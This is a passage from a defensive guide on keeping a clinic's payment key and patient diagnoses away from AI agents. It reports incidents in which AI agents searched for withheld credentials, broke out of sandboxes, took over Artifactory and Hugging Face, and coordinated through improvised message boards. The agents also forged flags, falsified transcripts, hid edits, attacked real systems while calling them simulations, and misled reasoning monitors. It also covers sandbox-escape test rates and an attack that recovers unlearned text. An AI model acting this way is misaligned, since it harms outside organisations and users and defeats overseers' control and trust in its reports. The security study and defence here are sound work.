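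The two threats can combine. If one agent leaves a note about a credential where other agents will read it, the note affects them much like a prompt injection. This happened at OpenAI, where messages from other agents led some models away from their assigned tasks.

### Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview that its staff used internally sometimes searched data about running programs for credentials. In several cases they obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, for messaging services, code storage and its own AI service. Such credentials generally let the holder read messages, change code or run more models.

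One version altered a running connector to try to change where it sent data. Some attempts came after software such as Claude Code had warned the model not to work around an obstacle.

In rare cases the model also hid what it had done. It once edited files without permission and kept the changes out of the project's Git history. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none by the final version.

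Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents of these and similar kinds. They happened in internal use, so they are better evidence about everyday work than the hacking tests described below. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete users' tasks and had no hidden goal.

Its tests had not revealed how serious the problem was, because they did not imitate long sessions on networked computers well. In tests of the model's tendencies, these versions looked safer than Claude Opus 4.6. The added risk came from their greater skill and the wider access people gave them.

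### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. They could download software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran for them. OpenAI's technical report describes what they obtained over the following days and in the two months before:

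| Date in 2026 | What the agents obtained | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| May | Six tokens of Hugging Face users, exposed on the internet. OpenAI had already given the agents a shared Artifactory credential | The tokens let them create a Hugging Face repository. The shared credential let them leave messages for one another |
| 26 June | Administrator rights on Artifactory, gained with the shared credential and an unknown flaw | Creating a lasting account and running commands on the service |
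| 10 July | 14 credentials of Hugging Face users, exposed in a public dataset | Writing to Hugging Face from those users' accounts |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's own production credentials | Administrator access to connected computers, and copies of private data and four private code repositories |
| 19 July | Tokens linked to OpenAI's store of secrets and its identity service | Opening routes from the internet that may have exposed some internal systems |

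The agents went to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, because they thought it might hold material about their tests. The agent that found the 14 credentials checked that they worked and posted them on an improvised message board for the others. The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator access in less than 13 hours. On 19 July, agents using a different model regained control of Artifactory with a signing key that earlier agents had left behind.

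Narrow permissions did limit one agent. It obtained temporary credentials for a single Hugging Face machine and could read that machine's details, but the system refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets.

OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses in its products so the test would measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. OpenAI had also let the agents work longer than its products allow, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox.

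Many tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. In a later experiment, the software and instructions from OpenAI's products reduced agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100. That result is preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its tests.

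### How the agents shared secrets

Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and a scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the main message board and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined it quickly. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but thought it would help the group.

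Agents are much more likely to get a credential if they share what they find. If each of 1,200 agents has an independent 0.1% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one does is about 70%. Sharing therefore raises each agent's chance of getting the credential from 0.1% to about 70%.

The agents also divided up the work. One handed out hundreds of assignments. Others took part in experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing the test but would give the group information. Some set up programs to send back information after the agents themselves had stopped running. This kind of sharing defeats limits that apply to each session separately.

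Within hours, the agents had also worked out a secret without stealing it. Each task required them to retrieve a "flag", data proving they had broken into the target. The test calculated its flags with HMAC, the function that Amazon's signatures rely on. The agents worked out the calculation, and Wijk and colleagues report that one agent used the default starting value and confirmed the result against a real flag. HMAC is secure only if its key is hard to guess. The clinic's keys must also be hard to guess, so the clinic should never leave a broker's default key in place.

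They did not simply submit the flags, because they wrongly believed that the test's scorer would check how they had obtained them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the main aim of the Hugging Face attack was to learn how the scorer worked.

The same belief led agents to research ways to falsify their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, where the agent had run a different command from the one shown. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may refer to different records. Either way, the clinic should check an agent's transcript against logs the agent cannot write to, such as Stripe's.

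Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, but these did not include all the agents' communication. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse this material, and acknowledge that these AI agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes.

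### Claude models on the real internet

Anthropic's incidents began with an open connection, so the models did not have to break out of anything. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed three of them on 30 July 2026, and Anthropic found a fourth in August. An outside partner had built hacking exercises around invented targets. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic later described what the models did:

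- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which gave the model access to a security company's database. Earlier in the run, the model had tried to use credentials for online payment services to pay for a phone number.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
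- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, but stopped when it realised they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

These models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. Each instance worked alone for 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

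Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to operational mistakes, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real, it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

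When Anthropic ran new monitors over the transcripts, those that read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's claims of a simulation as true. The filters that block actions in real time reliably caught such behaviour. A monitor for the clinic's agent should therefore judge the refund itself and give little weight to the agent's explanation.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after correctly describing the environment as simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real systems.

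In a separate test, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The model's safeguards against hacking were again off.

Training may partly explain such behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of exercises that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it behaved worse than it had before this training. OpenAI also found that its research model had earned rewards in training for probing systems outside its task. But Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and it does not think cheating in training explains all such behaviour.

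### Tempting Claude with credentials outside its sandbox

The newest models leave credentials alone much more often. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, by two Anthropic researchers (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), describes a test in which Claude gets routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful, such as a credential or a file, just outside. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), a model that leaves the sandbox ends up in a second one that is cut off from the real world.

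The table combines those results with figures Anthropic published when it released Mythos 5.2, as reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The misuse figures come from Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*.

| Model | Used outside credentials or files | Misused what it found |
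|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

The second column of figures is lower partly because it counts only uses that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. Most of the scenarios behind the first column had no solution inside the sandbox, so the rates do not predict how often a model would use such credentials in everyday work. If a model had an independent 3.1% chance of using them in each such scenario, it would have a 96% chance of doing so at least once in 100 scenarios, but nobody knows how often a clinic's agent would face one.

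The recent models still looked outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21–32% of the Siren scenarios. Clubic reports that models did this 68–96% less often when researchers described the sandbox and gave them six rules for it. The rate fell to about 2% or less for recent models, but Mythos 5 still left the sandbox in nearly a quarter of cases. Clear rules take almost no effort to write, so the clinic should include them, along with an instruction to stop and ask when a refund needs access the agent does not have.

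The recent models may have behaved well because they suspected a test. They mentioned that they might be in a test in 43–67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. The researchers do not know how much of the improvement comes from this suspicion and how much from training. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass every trial at the clinic and then look for the payment key during real work.

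### What is known about ordinary use

The clinic's agent has an easier job than these models had. Nobody asks it to hack anything, and its provider's safeguards are normally on. But it can still be given a task it cannot complete, such as a refund that its key does not allow, and many of these searches began that way.

Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found one class of unwanted actions, aimed at completing users' tasks, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked. At a rate just under that limit, an agent that gives 1,000 responses a day would take such an action about once every ten days. The clinic's rate could be far lower, or higher if its refunds often fail. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 also used a flaw in its sandbox to read files it should not have reached, which Anthropic rated as low in severity.

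These figures cover only behaviour that the monitors recognised. Apart from those in the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, they come largely from the companies that made the models. There is still no reliable estimate of how often an agent with normal safeguards looks for a secret in a business like the clinic.

### Which assumptions survive

Each of the four methods relies on assumptions about what an agent can or will do. No published work appears to test an enclave, a clean room with differential privacy, or encrypted computation against a self-directed model, so the judgements about those methods are inferences.

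| Method | Assumption | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | The agent's login to the broker gives it no further power | Only if the broker has no flaw the agent can exploit |
| Broker | The agent has no other credentials | No. It may find some in its sandbox or online |
| Broker | Limits on refunds hold | Yes, while the broker's code is correct and the agent cannot change it |
| Enclave | The agent does not control the host | Doubtful if agents share or manage the machine |
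| Enclave | The approved code is safe | Not against an agent that finds a mistake in it |
| Clean room | Agents do not pool their answers | No, so they must all share one privacy budget |
| Clean room | Queries are the only route to the records | Only if the database is isolated too |
| Encrypted computation | Nobody can decrypt without the key | Yes, unless the agent finds the key or a weakness in the scheme |
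| Encrypted computation | Servers with different shares do not collude | Doubtful if copies of one model manage them |

The closest thing to a broker in these incidents was Artifactory, a trusted program outside the sandboxes that fetched things the agents could not reach. The agents had a low-level login to it, and they gained control of it in June and again in July, using a different flaw each time. Infisical's broker also gives each agent a token that only lets it send requests. The clinic has to assume that a persistent agent will try to use such a token to gain more access.

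OpenAI also reports that agents captured credentials by getting services to repeat them back, which is another reason for the clinic's broker to write its own short replies.

A broker protects only the keys put in it. The 14 Hugging Face credentials were on the public internet, so a broker at OpenAI could not have hidden them. The clinic should therefore search its own files and public code for forgotten keys before starting the agent. A broker that removes any credential the agent supplies, as CapSeal does, also blocks keys the agent found elsewhere.

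An enclave would help if an agent took over the broker's host. This is now plausible, since two of OpenAI's agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandboxes. If the broker ran in an enclave on such a machine, the agent could not simply read the payment key from memory. It would need an attack that works from the host, such as StackWarp, or a flaw in the broker itself.

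Attestation could also catch a substituted program. One of OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted program in Artifactory's store with its own version, though OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it. If an agent replaced the clinic's broker this way, the substitute would fail attestation unless the agent also had a stolen attestation key.

Differential privacy limits what an agent can learn from the clean room's answers, whatever its motive, but it doesn't stop the agent from reading the database directly. At Hugging Face, one agent used a shared credential to read ten protected rows of a dataset directly. If the clinic's agent found a database password, it could bypass the clean room in the same way.

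Encryption also works the same way whatever the agent's purpose, but secret sharing needs servers that do not pool their shares. The clinic should therefore not let copies of one model administer all three of its servers. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents from one another, but they found a way to communicate through a shared service. Different companies should run the clinic's servers, and the servers should not share a software store or administrator.

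### Why isolation is still the better protection

As with injections, training and instructions only make a leak less likely, while isolation works whatever the model is trying to do. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) notes that Anthropic instructs Managed Agents customers not to count the model's behaviour as a security control.

Isolation has a mixed record. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also reviewed recent internal tests and found no model that had broken out of its sandbox software to reach forbidden outside systems, though models did exploit some configuration errors. In another test, Mythos Preview could not find a new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox. OpenAI's agents did get out, partly through previously unknown flaws. Kaviani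 expects models to keep finding such flaws even as companies strengthen their systems.

Across its products, Anthropic has found that widely used isolation software held up, and that the part that failed was a network filter it had built itself for Claude Cowork. Its engineers conclude that the weakest layer is usually the one a company builds itself. But buying software does not solve the problem, since Artifactory is a commercial product. The filter and Artifactory both had to accept requests from agents and act on them with access the agents lacked. A credential broker does the same, so it is likely to be one of the first things a self-directed model examines.

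This is a reason to keep the broker small and separate, but not to give the agent the key, because then the agent could read it without exploiting any flaw. The clinic can run a separate broker for each agent, with no storage that other agents can read, and block all other network traffic. Separate brokers cannot keep a shared count of refunds, so each needs its own fixed allowance.

OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security goal, because a model may find a way past any one of them. The clinic's most independent control is at Stripe. If an agent took over the broker and copied the payment key, Stripe would still enforce the key's permissions and could hold each refund for a person to approve.

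## Responding when an agent has learned a secret

If the payment key reaches the clinic's agent, the clinic should stop the agent, replace the key, look for anything made with it, search for copies and tell the people affected. It should follow this order because an agent that is still running can undo each later step.

### Stopping the agent and replacing the key

On 27 June 2026, eight days before its Artifactory clean-up, OpenAI traced a network alert to the agents' improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 19 July another alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the agents at 17:37. Between those times, the agents read 956 stored secrets and created an administrator account. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

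Stopping the agent includes stopping any programs it started, since these can keep running after it stops. The clinic should save the logs and the sandbox's disk before deleting anything. If the clinic revokes a key while the agent is still running, the agent may look for another. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that found its token had expired and considered making a new one, but decided to wait. But if an outsider may have the key, the clinic should revoke it immediately, because the outsider could still use it after the agent is stopped.

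Attackers probably reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers took a privileged token in late February, and the Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. The attackers used credentials that still worked to publish an altered Trivy on 19 March. The team contained that attack within about three hours, but the attackers were back on 22 March. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* adds that the team did not revoke all the old credentials at once. For a few days, an attacker with a working token could have used it to read the new secrets.

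The clinic should therefore revoke every exposed credential before it issues replacements, even though refunds stop in the meantime. It should not use the seven-day overlap that Stripe offers for routine changes. Afterwards it should send a request with the old key and confirm that Stripe refuses it. This check would have exposed the mistakes at Cline, which deleted the wrong token, and at LiteLLM, which never revoked a key it had marked for revocation.

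### What the agent made with the key

Replacing the clinic's key doesn't undo what was done with the old one. Refunds already sent don't come back, and whoever downloaded patient data still has it. A second key that the agent created may still work, and so may a public link to an uploaded file.

On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created, and it disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. The most dangerous thing that remained was Artifactory's signing key, which the service used to certify its own tokens. Earlier agents had left the encrypted key in a readable cache, together with the means to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. The agents that found these on 19 July could make new administrator tokens at any time. Revoking their tokens one by one would not have kept the agents out while the service still trusted the key.

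The clinic should list every key, account, link and permission created since the agent could first have read the payment key, which may have been long before anyone noticed the leak. It should remove any that no one on staff can explain.

### Finding copies and telling people

Searching for the exact text of a secret finds only some of the copies. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that agents often search documents through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the text, and that attackers can turn these numbers back into text. A search for a patient's diagnosis would miss a copy stored as an embedding.

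The investigation can also create more copies of the secret. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff responding to the July attack first sent the attack logs to commercial AI models, whose safeguards blocked the requests. The company then switched to an open model on its own computers and analysed more than 17,000 events in hours. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials mentioned in the logs from leaving the company. The clinic likewise should not paste logs that contain a diagnosis into an outside AI service.

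Hugging Face also rebuilt the affected machines, advised its users to replace their tokens, told the police and promised to contact anyone whose data was affected. Early contact helps investigators too. Willison notes that OpenAI discovered its part in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack.

The clinic mainly has to tell Stripe and anyone who lost money when a key leaks. If a diagnosis leaks, it has to tell the patient, because only she can decide whether to warn relatives or prepare for questions from an employer.

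### Secrets without a replacement

| What the agent learned | What the clinic can change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A payment key | Issue a new key | Anything done or made with the old one |
| The layout of the clinic's systems | Move or rename parts, at considerable cost | Most of the layout |
| A weakness in the broker | Fix it | Knowledge of where similar weaknesses may be |
| A patient's diagnosis | Nothing | The diagnosis |
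| A fact inferred from other records | Delete some of those records | The conclusion, wherever someone wrote it down |

Inferred facts are hard to delete because the agent can work them out again. Suppose the clinic deletes a note that a patient has bipolar disorder. The agent may still have records of her appointments with a psychiatrist and the bills for her lithium tests, which together point to the same diagnosis.

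Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, measured this with 456 invented secrets in long conversations. Each secret also left a trail of ordinary messages that never stated it. Let *D* be the messages that state the secret, and let each set *S* be a smallest group of other messages that together imply it. Deleting the messages in *X* removes the secret only if

*D* ⊆ *X*, and *X* ∩ *S* ≠ ∅ for every *S*.

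Removing a secret requires deleting every message that states it directly and at least one message from each group that together reveals it. There were about 16 such groups per secret, but they overlapped, so deleting three well-chosen messages from the trail was enough on average.

Zhang and colleagues deleted the direct statements of the secret and everything derived from them. A model given the remaining records about the secret still picked the right answer from four choices in 85–99% of cases, even with the option to decline. They then had a model choose ten more messages to delete, twice as many as any secret required. The secret was still recoverable in 39–76% of cases, often because the search for related messages had missed some of them.

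The agents seemed to have forgotten much more than they had. With one type of memory, an agent using its own search answered 57–60% of the questions after the first deletion, although what remained was enough to answer 96–99%. Asking the clinic's agent whether it remembers a diagnosis is therefore a poor test of whether the diagnosis can still be recovered. Zhang and colleagues designed every trail to reveal its secret, so these rates are probably higher than for ordinary conversations, but medical records often leave strong trails too.

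### What deletion achieves in each place

| Place | What deletion achieves | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Ending the session removes the secret from the model's view | The saved transcript and any notes |
| Memory files | Removes the chosen note | Summaries, search indexes and backups |
| Logs | Removes the entry, but also evidence | Copies in monitoring systems |
| Other agents | Nothing, unless the clinic clears their memories too | Whatever they passed on |
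| Model weights | Makes the model less likely to repeat the secret | Traces that further training or rewording can bring out |

OpenAI's agents are an example of the first row. Wijk and colleagues explain that resetting an agent's container restored the agent's memory to an earlier state but left its posts on the message board, where it could read them again.

Memory files multiply because agents write new memories from old ones. In a test in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns. Deleting a memory may leave its text in unused parts of the database and in backups. The popular memory tool mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

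According to *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), the consumer products ChatGPT and Copilot both let users delete whole conversations. ChatGPT also lets them remove information from its saved summaries, and Copilot lets them delete individual saved facts. Removing only the message that contains a secret is not enough, because the model's later replies may refer to the secret.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) compared agents that had seen an invented code with otherwise identical agents that had not. The researchers deleted the record containing the code but left a summary made from it. When asked a single question, the agents that had seen the code gave it in about two thirds of cases, and the others never did. This is unsurprising, because the summary repeated the original text word for word. In a harder version, only separate pieces of the code and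 a public rule for joining them remained, and three models rebuilt the code in 62–99% of cases.

Deleting or rebuilding every summary that drew on the record stopped all recovery in the tests. This worked because the software had a complete list of which summaries came from which records. The clinic should require such a list before it lets an agent keep memories, since it can't reliably reconstruct one after a leak.

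### Removing a fact from a model's weights

Reading a file doesn't change a model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. A patient's diagnosis gets into the weights only if someone later trains a model on the agent's transcripts. The clinic can prevent this by choosing a provider that agrees not to train on its data.

The only exact way to remove a fact from a model's weights is to train the model again without it. *TRACE* (2026) calls this impractical for large language models because of the cost. Developers instead use approximate machine unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, so the model becomes less likely to produce it.

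The evidence that these methods remove facts is poor. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites several studies in which models revealed "forgotten" information when someone rephrased a question or translated it into another language. A little more training can also bring the knowledge back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 evaluation by Deeb and Roger in which such training recovered more than 88% of the knowledge.

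Newer methods do better but still have this weakness. The method in *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 in one test of forgetting and general usefulness, where the next best scored 0.83. It did worse after the researchers retrained the model for one pass on the forgotten data. That is a harsh test, because the model may simply have learned the data again. The method in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* changes parts of the model's internal representations that retraining tends not to change, and it kept more of the knowledge suppressed.

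Unlearning can even help a thief who has copies of the model from before and after. *TRACE* describes an attack with three steps:

1. Compare the numbers that represent each word or part of a word in the two copies. The ones that changed probably appeared in the deleted text.
2. Build sentences from those words, and keep the ones that the old copy finds much more likely than the new copy does.
3. Extend the best beginnings into complete texts.

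On one benchmark, the attack recovered 92–96% of the deleted texts word for word from a 13-billion-parameter model, whichever of six unlearning methods the researchers had used. They had trained the model specially on those texts, which may have made them easier to recover than something it had seen once among billions of pages. The attacker also needs full access to copies of the model from before and after unlearning. But companies often keep old copies so they can audit or reverse a change, and a deleted diagnosis is still in the old copy.

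OpenAI isolated its research model by stopping all training and use of the model and its derivatives, moving the weights to restricted storage and removing the other copies. It reported that the whole model family had been shut down by 23 July, then found one more version on 29 July. Companies evidently have to search for copies of weights as carefully as for copies of keys.

### The rebuilt message board

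OpenAI replaced its compromised Artifactory service on 6 July, which erased the agents' message board. It also revoked the shared credential and blocked the flaw the agents had used. Two days later, agents that had been in training while the old board existed built another by creating folders in the new service and writing messages in the folders' names.

This suggests that erasing the board did not remove whatever made the agents build it. OpenAI found that models had occasionally learned to communicate through improvised channels during training, which then reinforced the habit. It thinks this probably made it easier for the agents to come up with a message board. The most serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during one training run.

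There is no proof that the agents remembered the old board when they built the new one, although Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* says they "recreated" it. Wijk and colleagues read the reasoning of the agent that started the main new board. It discovered that it could create folders, but only after about seven more hours on its task did it realise that it could use folder names to ask other agents for help. It did not know about a smaller board that others had started a few hours earlier. The agents also had the same reasons as before to look for help, because they again had impossible tasks and a shared service. The agents that built the first board in May did so without an earlier one to remember.

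An agent's written reasoning may leave out influences from its training, so this does not rule out a memory in the weights either. Wijk and colleagues could not question the model and did not investigate its training. A better test would follow the design Saleh and colleagues used for deleted records. It would train a second model the same way but without any message board, give both models the same tasks, and compare how often each builds a message board. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

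Even a clear difference might show only that the model had learned something general, such as that shared folders can carry messages, rather than that it remembered a particular password or patient. For the clinic, this means that clearing an agent's files does not undo any training the model has had in the meantime.

### The clinic's timetable

Suppose an error message shows the agent the payment key at 9:40, and the agent has also copied one patient's diagnosis into its notes. A receptionist notices at 10:00. The times below are illustrative.

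| Time | Payment key | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Stop the agent and save its logs | The same steps stop it from spreading the diagnosis further |
| 10:05 | Revoke the old key, then give the broker a new one | No replacement exists |
| 10:10 | Confirm that Stripe refuses the old key | Close off the agent's notes to other agents |
| By noon | Check every refund, key and link made since 9:40 | Trace every person and program that received it |
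| Same day | Delete copies of the old key, which no longer works | Delete the notes and everything derived from them, and ask the AI provider what it keeps |
| Within days | Settle any wrongful refunds | Tell the patient what leaked and who may have it |
| A year later | The old key is worthless | The diagnosis is as sensitive as ever |

The key takes minutes to replace partly because only the broker needs the new one.

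### Matching protection to replaceability

The most the clinic can lose through a leaked payment key depends on how many days pass before someone notices the leak and revokes the key. A leaked diagnosis can't be revoked, so its exposure never ends. The secrets that are hardest to replace therefore deserve the strictest methods, even when a leaked key would cost more money in the first week.

A broker with tight limits and a quick way to revoke the key is reasonable protection for the payment key. The clinic should keep diagnoses out of the agent's context wherever totals are enough, and answer managers' questions through reviewed queries or differential privacy. It should also keep reports of weaknesses in its systems from the agent, at least until those weaknesses are fixed.

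Some tasks, such as writing a referral letter, require knowing the patient's diagnosis. The clinic can give these tasks to a separate agent that handles one patient at a time, keeps no memory between sessions and cannot message other agents. A person can send the letter, and the clinic can then delete the whole session without having to work out which later notes came from it.
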